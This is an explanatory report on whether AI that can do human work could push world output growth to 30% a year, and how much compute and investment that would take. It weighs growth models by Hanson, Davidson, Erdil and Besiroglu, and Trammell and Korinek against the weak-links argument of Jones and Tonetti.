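# Could AI automation drive explosive economic growth, and how much compute would it take?

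## What explosive growth means and why labour limits growth today

Explosive economic growth is a hypothetical acceleration in which the world economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The models behind the idea come from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades and centuries. Current interest in the idea comes from AI. Some economists and AI researchers argue that if AI could do human work, the slow growth of the workforce would no longer limit output. Others argue that any work still left to people would continue to limit growth. Both sides mostly agree that people are the scarce input in today's economy, because more spending can't produce many more of them within a few years.

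### A year of 30% growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when GWP exceeds its highest previous annual level by 30% or more. They compare with the previous peak so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. During the pandemic, for example, world output per person fell by 3.9% in 2020 and rose by 5.5% in 2021, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, which left it only 1.4% above its 2019 peak (own arithmetic: 0.961 × 1.055 = 1.014).

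Sustained growth of 30% a year doubles output in 2.6 years (own arithmetic, ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's summary of his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. In an economy moving ten times as fast, the same change would take seven years.

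Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold. The world's 3% growth rate includes population growth; the UN Statistics Division puts world growth per person at 1.9% in 2024, close to the American pace. Such steady growth is the exception over longer periods, though it makes 30% look outlandish. Davidson cites estimates that ten thousand years ago world output took about 3,000 years to double, but cautions that data so old are highly uncertain.

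### Output from workers and machines

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function. The simplest one in common use is

Y = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, and K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment. A is productivity, how much the economy gets out of given workers and capital, which better technology and organisation raise. The exponent a is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the number of workers rises by one per cent. One per cent more capital raises output by about (1−a) per cent. In a competitive economy, a also equals the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, which is roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The examples below use 0.7, as Erdil and Besiroglu do.

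The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output. For example, duplicating every factory and its crew would double production. Doubling only the machines raises output by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The table extends this calculation, which is our own and assumes a = 0.7 and constant productivity.

| Machines (today = 1) | Output with today's workers | Output per machine | Output if workers grow in step |
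|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 0.04 | 100 |

With the same number of workers, ten times as many machines would only double output. Economists call this diminishing returns, and Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, illustrates it with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most would raise world output. A second billion would still help somewhat, but after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because a laptop needs somebody to use it.

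To reach 30% growth through machines alone, a country would have to expand its capital stock 2.4-fold in the first year (own arithmetic: 1.3^(1/0.3) = 2.40). Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, so the United States would need $98 trillion of new equipment that year, more than three times its annual output. After five years of such growth, a country would have 79 times its original capital but only 3.7 times its original output.

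### How far one input can replace another

The formula includes an assumption about how well machines can make up for missing workers. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another.

Suppose a restaurant has two tasks, cooking and serving. New ovens let the kitchen cook a hundred times as fast, while the waiters carry plates at the old speed. If every dinner needs a fixed amount of each task, σ is 0 and the restaurant serves no more dinners than before. If the kitchen can relieve the waiters a little, say by sending out large shared dishes, σ might be 0.5, and output about doubles. At σ = 1, output rises tenfold. At σ = 2, when a buffet can take over most of what waiters do, it rises thirtyfold. (These figures are my own arithmetic, using dinners = (½C^ρ + ½S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ, cooking C goes from 1 to 100 and serving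 S stays at 1. For σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × S.) When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the slow one limits total output. At σ = 0.5, output could at most double, even if cooking took no time.

The production function above has σ = 1 between workers and machines. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek take σ to be at most 1 today. If it is below 1, the table overstates how much machines can raise output. With σ = 0.5, and capital still earning 30% of income at the start, no quantity of machines could raise output by more than 43% (own arithmetic: 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43).

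### The input that investment cannot buy

An input is accumulable if an economy can increase it by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable because a society that grows richer can build more of them the next year. Human labour does not accumulate along with output in this way, as Trammell and Korinek point out, so it becomes the scarcer factor and holds output back. Greater wealth also no longer leads to larger families. Davidson dates this change to about 1880, when people in richer countries began choosing to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. Almost everyone who will join the workforce in the next fifteen years is already alive, including most of the 1.2 billion young people who, by the count in the World Bank's *The Global Jobs Challenge*, reach working age in developing economies between 2025 and 2035.

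About 3.6 billion people are in work today. The standard estimates come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Its *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026) projects unemployment of 4.9% for the year, or about 186 million people. That implies a labour force of 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion are in work (own arithmetic: 186 million ÷ 0.049 = 3.80 billion, less 186 million = 3.61 billion). Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of ILO findings, gives 2.1 billion workers in informal jobs, and the UN Statistics Division puts such jobs at 57.9% of employment, which also implies a total of about 3.6 billion.

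An oil-price shock from the Middle East crisis would barely change this figure. The ILO's May update to *Employment and Social Trends* (2026) estimates that it would reduce working hours by the equivalent of 14 million full-time jobs in 2026 and 38 million in 2027, the latter about 1% of the total. More importantly, the 3.6 billion includes anyone who worked for pay or profit for at least one hour in the survey week, as Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* (2026) explains, so someone who cleans windscreens for coins counts the same as a surgeon.

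This workforce is growing slowly, and its growth is slowing. Employment rose by 1.3% in 2024, according to the *World Employment and Social Outlook 2025* (2025), and the ILO projects 1.0% for 2026, with a small decline in high-income countries. At 1% a year, the workforce would take 70 years to double. Drawing more adults into work could help, but the share of people aged 15 and over with jobs fell from 62.1% in 1991 to 58.1% in 2024, according to FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for World* (2025), a series from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's economic database. Even if everyone in that age group had a job, including students and pensioners, the workforce would be only 1.72 times its present size, and output with today's machines would be 1.46 times its present level (own arithmetic: 1 ÷ 0.581 = 1.72; 1.72^0.7 = 1.46).

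Most of today's growth therefore comes from making each worker more effective. Trammell and Korinek estimate that this kind of technology has grown about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. If the whole world matched that rate, the workforce grew 1% a year, and machines grew in step with output, output growth would be close to the familiar 3%. To reach 30% with the same workforce growth, each worker's effectiveness would have to rise by about 29% every year.

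### Jumps, faster growth and runaway growth

A change in the economy can raise the level of output once (a level effect) or raise the rate at which output grows from then on (a growth effect). Suppose a country raises investment from 20% to 30% of its income. Its stock of machines grows for some decades, until the extra investment only replaces the larger number that wear out each year. This level effect leaves output 19% above its old path, with growth back at its old rate (own arithmetic: capital stops building up when investment equals wear, which makes output proportional to the investment rate to the power 0.3/0.7, and 1.5^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19). A lasting rise in growth from 2% to 3% a year, which is a growth effect, overtakes that 19% within 18 years, and the gap keeps widening.

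A level effect can still meet the definition of explosive growth if it happens fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu give rapid automation over a few years as one route to 30% annual growth, and they accept that the surge might be temporary. A one-off doubling of output adds less than 3% a year if it takes 25 years, but if it takes two and a half years, output grows by 32% a year before growth returns to normal.

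Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, whereas under exponential growth it stays constant. Even at a steady 30% a year, exponential growth never makes output infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu write hyperbolic growth as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, meaning that the yearly addition to output is proportional to output raised to a power c. With c equal to 1, growth is exponential. With c above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. An economy growing at 3% with c = 1.5 would grow at 4.3% after 20 years, 7.5% after 40 and 30% after 60, and its output would become infinite in year 67. With c = 1.1, growth would reach only 4.3% after a century, and output would become infinite after 333 years (own arithmetic: the growth rate after t years is g ÷ (1 − (c−1) × g × t), with g = 0.03). Hyperbolic growth can therefore stay slow for a very long time. In a real economy, some limit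 that the model leaves out would take hold before output became infinite.

### Measuring the capacity of chips

AI labour might escape the limits on human labour because it would run on computer chips, which factories can make in growing numbers. Analysts measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision common in AI work. Because newer and older chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents before adding them up. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and usable at a given time. Part of it trains new models or runs experiments. The rest, called inference compute, runs finished models, and only this part does work for customers.

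Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word memo is about 2,000 tokens. Chip capacity limits how many tokens models can process in a day, so tokens are one possible way to convert chip capacity into an amount of work. That amount can be expressed in digital workers, where one digital worker is the running AI capacity that does as much in a day as one human worker, on tasks the AI can do. Another way is to compare chips with the human brain. Erdil and Besiroglu adopt a best guess that the brain computes at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of a single H100, though a chip that matches the brain's speed may not do the same amount of work.

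Digital workers able to do every human task would add to L in the production function just as people do, and an economy could use its own output to build more of them. Could they raise world output by 30% in one year, or by 30% every year for many years? And how many chips would that take, given a human workforce of 3.6 billion?

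## The case that growth explodes once workers can be built

If an economy could build workers as it builds machines, a shortage of labour would no longer limit output. Every argument for explosive growth from AI relies on this change, and none requires AI to be smarter than people. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Besiroglu said the argument requires only a flexible substitute for human labour that money can buy more of. A machine that duplicated people would also meet this requirement.

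Even so, matching people is a demanding requirement. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists cutting-edge research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories among the jobs AI would have to do. Besiroglu had in mind systems far more capable than the language models of 2024, and possibly robots too. He had seen estimates that people could do about 30% of American jobs remotely, and he thought automating only those would not be enough for many of the arguments for explosive growth to hold.

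### An early estimate of 45% a year

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), modelled how such machines would affect growth under deliberately cautious assumptions. His model has three inputs: labour, computers, and all other capital, including education. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. A computer that can do human work counts as labour. Investors start building these machines only once computers are cheap enough for the machines to earn back their cost, and then build as many as the economy can profitably employ.

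The steady growth rate in this model is

growth = (technology growth + a × population growth + m × rate of computer price decline) ÷ (1 − k − m)

where a, m and k are the exponents on labour, computers and other capital. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. They add up to less than 1, so doubling every input does not quite double output, which keeps the estimate low. Before machines can do human work, the formula gives (0.010 + 0.00375 + 0.0069) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterwards labour's exponent passes to computers, so a falls to 0 and m rises to 0.27. The formula then gives (0.010 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

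Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. If human labour kept an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months, which is still faster than at 30% annual growth. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between jobs, which means that a shortage of human labour slows growth but can't cap output.

The result depends far more on falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling just as the machines took over, growth would be 0.010 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3% again. Growth of 30% a year would require the price to halve at least every 3.7 years (own arithmetic, using Hanson's formula and his other values).

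Machines could take over jobs quickly. In a second version of the model, they move into one type of job after another, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Hanson supposes that this advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way through this order as in the job one quarter of the way through. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

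### Ideas, output and workers

In Hanson's main estimate, technology improves at a fixed pace however large the economy becomes. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI workers would also speed up technological progress, and he looks for evidence in the distant past. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop made growth speed up, and growth levelled off soon after extra output stopped leading to larger populations in richer countries. The loop could start again if extra output were used to build AI systems that produce new ideas.

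One piece of evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five cases are very few, and most research on very long-run growth favours another explanation, a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. That explanation gives less reason to expect another acceleration. Davidson thinks the loop probably played an important part, but he accepts that the ancient data are too uncertain to settle the matter.

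Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the loop to 12,000 years of output estimates, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson doesn't accept this as a forecast, because the model assumes that more output still produces more people. He would trust it only if AI could replace human workers. He gives less weight to the objection that 30% growth is far outside experience. World growth was about 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900, so a similar objection in 1400 would have ruled out the modern economy.

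### Why harder research need not stop the loop

New ideas have become more expensive to find, which might seem to doom any such loop. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how expensive they would have to become. Once AI can do all human work, everything used in production is something the economy can build, and they write

Y = A × K^β

Here K covers machines and AI workers together, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. If doubling K doubles output, β is 1. Productivity, A, improves through research:

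growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × R^λ

R is research effort. A larger φ means progress gets harder more quickly as technology advances. A λ below 1 means doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress, for example because teams duplicate one another's work.

Whether growth speeds up depends on how much further output rises after an initial 1% increase, if the economy keeps investing the same shares of output. Research effort rises by 1%, which raises the growth rate of A by λ per cent. Productivity rises above its old path until it is λ/φ per cent higher, when the added difficulty of research cancels the added effort. K also ends up 1% higher, which adds β per cent to output. The initial 1% rise therefore leads to a further rise of λ/φ + β per cent. If that sum is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth is hyperbolic. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and growth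 fades unless something else, such as a rising population, sustains it. Growth stays steady only if the sum is exactly 1.

The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research, meaning the number of times productivity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the American economy from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only about 25% (own arithmetic: 2^0.32 = 1.25). Growth is still hyperbolic if β is above 0.68, because β and λ/φ then add up to more than 1. Today's economy falls short because people are not part of K. With an exponent of 0.3 on machines, the sum would be only 0.62, even if research effort could grow as fast as output.

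Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition in different notation. They put the natural-resource share of income below 5%, so treating land and minerals as fixed would lower β only to about 0.95. They cite a newer estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that returns to research are about 0.6, in which case β would need to exceed only 0.4. That estimate accounts for the fall in average ability as more people become researchers.

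Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a condition for explosive growth, but it only guarantees that growth accelerates. With β = 1, λ = 1 and returns of 0.32, the growth rate rises in proportion to output to the power 0.24, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.18. An economy would need 124 years to reach 30% annual growth if it started at 3%, 27 years if it started at 10%, and seven years if it started at 20% (own arithmetic, from the growth equation in the paper's appendix). How soon growth explodes therefore depends heavily on how fast the economy grows just after AI workers arrive.

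### How cheap a digital worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that starting rate with a model in which technology stands still. Any growth comes from building more workers and more machines. Output follows the familiar formula, Y = A × L^a × K^(1−a), where L now counts human and digital workers together and K is other capital. Ignoring wear for the moment, both stocks grow through investment:

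yearly addition to L = s × x × Y ÷ p

yearly addition to K = s × (1−x) × Y

The saving rate s is the share of output the economy invests, x is the share of investment that goes into digital workers, and p is the price of one digital worker.

In the long run L and K grow at the same rate, g, so the ratio between them matches the ratio between their yearly additions:

L/K = x ÷ ((1−x) × p)

The growth rate is the yearly addition to K divided by K, which is s × (1−x) × A × (L/K)^a. Putting in the ratio gives

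g = s × A × p^(−a) × x^a × (1−x)^(1−a)

Growth is fastest when x equals a, which means spending 70% of investment on digital workers if a is 0.7. The last two factors then multiply to 0.54. For A, Erdil and Besiroglu use the American economy of 2019, with output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. These figures make A about 2,337, so g = 1,262 × s ÷ p^0.7. Growth reaches 30% if

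p ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Recalculating the constant from the appendix gives about $151,000, which confirms it, but the result depends on the inputs. If output were $19 trillion, the same year's figure in 2012 dollars, the constant would be $141,000. With the 165 million workers the paper lists elsewhere, it would be $165,000 (own arithmetic). Neither change would alter the conclusion much. An economy that invested everything it produced could pay about $150,000 per digital worker and still grow by 30% a year, while one that invested a fifth could pay about $15,000.

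In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the price at exactly that level, $15,000. They assumed that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, 10^15 FLOP per second or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and estimated that a dollar bought 2 × 10^18 FLOP. At that price, a saving rate of 0.2 is enough. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

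That hardware price is out of date, and the calculation also has a problem with its units. The paper's figure for computation per dollar spreads the cost of an H100 over three years of use, so the $15,000 is the cost of running a digital worker for one year. The investment equation should use the cost of installing one. The paper assumes a $30,000 chip, $30,000 of energy over three years, and a top speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in low-precision arithmetic, used at 40%. One chip then does the work of 1.6 brains, which makes the installed price $37,500 and the required saving rate 0.38 (own arithmetic: $60,000 ÷ 1.6 = $37,500; (37,500 ÷ 150,000)^0.7 = 0.38).

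Cheaper chips have probably made up for this since. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years. If that trend held for three years, the $37,500 would fall to about $16,300 in 2026, and the required saving rate would fall to 0.21. The 2026 price is an extrapolation, not a market quotation. The model also leaves out the effect of demand on chip prices, and an economy putting 70% of its investment into digital workers would need a great many chips.

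The paper's main calculation understates the effect of wear. If chips last three years, the economy must replace a third of its digital workers every year before it can add more. The table shows the saving rate needed for 30% growth with and without that replacement. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume that 70% of capital is in digital workers and that other capital doesn't wear out.

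| Basis for the price | Price of a digital worker | Saving rate needed, no wear | Saving rate needed, chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate as published | $15,000 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2023 installed price, extended to 2026 | $16,300 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 2023 installed price | $37,500 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Published estimate, ten times the computation | $150,000 | 1.00 | Impossible |
| 2026 price, ten times the computation | $163,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

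Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in a footnote that if both chips and other capital wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 0.4, a level East Asian countries have reached.

The paper is too quick to dismiss delays in investment. Factories and power stations take years to build, and an appendix models investment that responds only gradually to available savings. If the typical lag is a little over three years, growth falls to 62% of what the simple formula gives. The paper treats this effect as safe to ignore, but it would cut 30% growth to 18.5%. Getting back to 30% would require doubling the saving rate (own calculation from the appendix's formula).

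The price also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial system for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000, several times the price of the computing, although mass production could lower that.

### If the work takes ten times as much computation

In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu called the amount of computation an AI worker needs the key uncertainty in this argument. The brain is only a reference point, and estimates of its speed vary widely. At Erdil and Besiroglu's higher figure of 10^16 FLOP per second, the published price of an AI worker rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow by 30% a year. If it saved 20% of its output, it would grow by 6% a year before depreciation (own arithmetic). Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in this case at the hardware prices of the time.

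Besiroglu was more optimistic in the interview. He said that growth could explode even if an AI worker cost about $100,000 a year, provided society invested enough of its income. By the paper's formula, society would have to invest 75% of output, nearly double the highest rate the paper mentions, even if $100,000 were the whole installed price rather than a yearly cost (own arithmetic: (100,000 ÷ 150,000)^0.7 = 0.75).

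A better reply is that the price will fall. If computing halves in price every 2.5 years, a tenfold cost disadvantage disappears in a little over eight years (own arithmetic: 2.5 × log₂ 10 = 8.3). Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware to become ten to a hundred times more cost-effective over the 10 to 20 years that capable AI might take to arrive. They also see no reason to think the brain is the most efficient possible design. Companies could copy their best AI system as often as they liked and spread the cost of training it over all the copies. This argument depends heavily on falling prices, as does Hanson's model. If digital workers are expensive at first, explosive growth would be delayed, but it would be ruled out only if they stayed expensive.

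Trammell and Korinek also argue that rising wages would eventually lead to the automation of all work, even if the necessary robots never got cheaper, as long as somebody could build them at some price. Suppose a robot that can do all human work has a fixed, very high price. If ordinary technology and investment keep raising wages, hiring a person becomes more expensive every year, until the robot is cheaper.

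### More workers or more for each person

Erdil and Besiroglu raise an important criticism of their own argument, which is that digital workers would add output without adding human consumers. Doubling the number of people might double world output and leave nobody better off, because the new people would consume the extra output. But if GWP leaves out whatever AI systems consume, the additional consumption has to go to a human population that is growing slowly. At 30% growth a year, output per person would be almost fourteen times as high after a decade (own arithmetic, with constant population: 1.3^10 = 13.8). At the American pace of 2% a year, the same rise takes more than 130 years, which gives people time to find many new things to buy. In a decade, people might find it much harder to use fourteen times as much of what the economy already makes.

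The authors partly agree, and expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to reach if AI can't speed up research. But they point out that living standards already vary widely, even within rich countries. Raising everyone in a country to the standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply its output many times over, and would take no new technology if resources were plentiful. Resources might run short, but that would limit an economy with more people just as much as one with richer people.

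This reply is convincing for housing space, medical attention and private tuition, which the rich already buy in quantities that most people can't afford. It is weaker for things that are valuable because few people can have them, such as a house on the best street in town. Unmet demand for the first kind of good is still probably enough for several years of 30% growth. It is much less clear that this demand could sustain such growth for decades without new products, so the argument is stronger if AI can also do research.

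Wages may not rise with output per person. Once machines do most jobs in Hanson's model, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, unless people place a high value on services that only humans can provide. Average human income can still rise quickly if people own a constant share of the capital, including the machine workers. Besiroglu expects much the same in the long run. He told Hear This Idea that wages could eventually fall below what a person needs to live on, though they might stay high for a time during automation. Trammell and Korinek find that wages stagnate if machines replace people perfectly and only machines improve, but can rise along with output if people remain slightly different from machines. A shortage of land or other resources could reverse that rise.

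### How far the result depends on the model

Trammell and Korinek bring many such models into one framework and show which assumptions matter. The table lists the main cases in which AI automates the production of goods and services.

| Assumptions | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Technology improves at a constant rate | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| The same, but natural resources are fixed | Growth is faster than today, then steady |
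| AI also automates research, which gets harder over time | Hyperbolic in most cases |
| The same, with very weak returns to research and fixed natural resources | Faster than today, but not hyperbolic |

All of these cases have faster growth than today, but they don't all reach 30%. With fixed natural resources earning 5% of income, the steady growth rate is 20 times the rate at which technology improves. If technology improved by 1% a year, growth would be 20%, and if it improved by 1.5%, growth would be 30% (own calculation from the review's formula).

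Growth could keep accelerating even if people saved less. If technology keeps improving and no input to production is in fixed supply, returns on investment keep rising. People who respond to those returns as economists usually assume then won't cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Partial automation could bring a one-time surge. It raises the separate question of how strongly the remaining tasks limit output. Erdil later helped simulate partial automation in a larger model, GATE (2025).

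### The odds they give

Hanson's paper gives no probability. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum essay for general readers, he wrote that he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that human-level machine intelligence could cause it. His 2001 paper cites his earlier projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a shift to an economy that doubles every one to two years. That shift has not happened, and Trammell and Korinek reported in September 2025 that growth was not rising.

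Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that growth then explodes. His central estimate is higher, at about 30% in the full report and about 25% in the summary for Open Philanthropy. In the summary, he also gives about a 40% chance of stagnation, with the world economy doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100. But he also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, although nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

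Assuming AI that can do most or all human work arrives by 2100, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33% to 66%. On the same assumption, they call anything below 20% unreasonably low. They also describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but in his report it is the overall probability by 2100. His conditional estimate is "more than one third", which is closer to theirs. Trammell and Korinek, who cover the widest range of models, decline to give odds.

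## The case that the tasks left to people keep growth slow

Many economists accept that growth could explode once machines do all work, but they expect automating the last tasks to take decades. Until then, they argue, essential tasks left to people would improve slowly and limit total output, however productive the machines became. They call these tasks weak links.

Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the argument its modern form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter that first circulated in 2017. They treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, and ask how growth could have stayed so steady throughout. In their model, growth can still explode if AI takes over all production and all research, but any tasks it can't do become bottlenecks. One of the three, Charles Jones of Stanford, has since tried to measure how much those bottlenecks matter in *Past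 Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). He also wrote an essay for a wider audience, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.

Jones and Tonetti's joint paper has several versions. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued the latest as a working paper on 23 November 2026. The figures below come from the draft of 29 March 2026 unless another date is given. That draft carries a warning that its numbers may change.

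### Steady growth through 150 years of inventions

American output per person kept growing at a steady 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. In slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones suggested that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next one.

Computers are his best example. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

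The share of income paid to the owners of computers follows the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti show that in American private business, computers earned about 3.7% of income at the start of the dot-com boom and 4.3% at its height, but only 3.0% now. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 would produce this result, because extra computing can't make up for a shortage of everything else.

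The idea of weak links goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the rest of the shuttle was sound. Many jobs also combine tasks that depend on one another. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. If machines take over three quarters of the tasks in a job, the remaining quarter can become more valuable.

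New technologies have also spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, and electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but people bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990.

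This history is good evidence that an economy can automate a great deal without growing faster. It is weaker evidence about a full substitute, an AI system that can do every task a human worker does, because every earlier machine left most kinds of work to people.

### A model of tasks

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, the economy needs a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one:

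output of task i = (machine productivity at i × machines used) + (human productivity at i × workers used)

Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, but σ between tasks is below 1. In simplified form, total output is

Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the output of task i and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better organisation. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task with enormous output then adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the total.

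A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. At the moment of the switch the two costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly and people do not. Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of costs × (machine improvement − human improvement)

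The baseline is what the economy would gain if machines improved only as fast as people do. New techniques count as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of studies on how easily machines replace workers, which found an average of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines, which makes replacement look easier, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ between tasks.

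### Asking a chatbot what machines had taken over

To use the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports with sources. For each industry, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950 as well as today. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, as a percentage, and Jones and Tonetti took the unweighted average.

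By this measure, the share of tasks automated (f) in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines replaced people in an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. An f of 81% is consistent with workers still receiving more than half of the economy's income, because in a weak-links model most income goes to the scarce tasks.

Growth in the effectiveness of labour averaged 2.3% a year. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain, and in the model this alone raises their effectiveness by the automation rate divided by (1−σ), or 2.4% a year. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year from everything else. Since total productivity grew by 1.2% a year and machines received about 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people (own check: −0.1 +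 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2).

People have hardly improved at their tasks once the effect of longer schooling is removed, as it is in the official figures. Jones and Tonetti give the example of inverting a matrix without a computer, which a graduate today would probably not do much better than a graduate in 1950.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that the machines' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%. Further improvement would then have made almost no difference. The economy would have lost at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth, or 87% before rounding.

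This is a share of productivity growth, not of all growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of the authors' February talk, attributes around half of economic growth to automation. The two figures are consistent because output per person has grown by 2% a year, and 1.0 point is about half of that.

| Assumptions | Machines' yearly lead over people | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
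|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the measured automation | 0.1 points | About 3% (own estimate) |

All four rows give lower bounds. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for the last row, but with a lead of only 0.1 points the figure can't be much above 3% (0.35 × 0.1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.03, own arithmetic). If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the evidence that automation drove past growth would almost disappear.

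Relying on ChatGPT's estimates is a serious weakness, because nobody has checked them against an independent measure. The instructions for the car industry even include a line about what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

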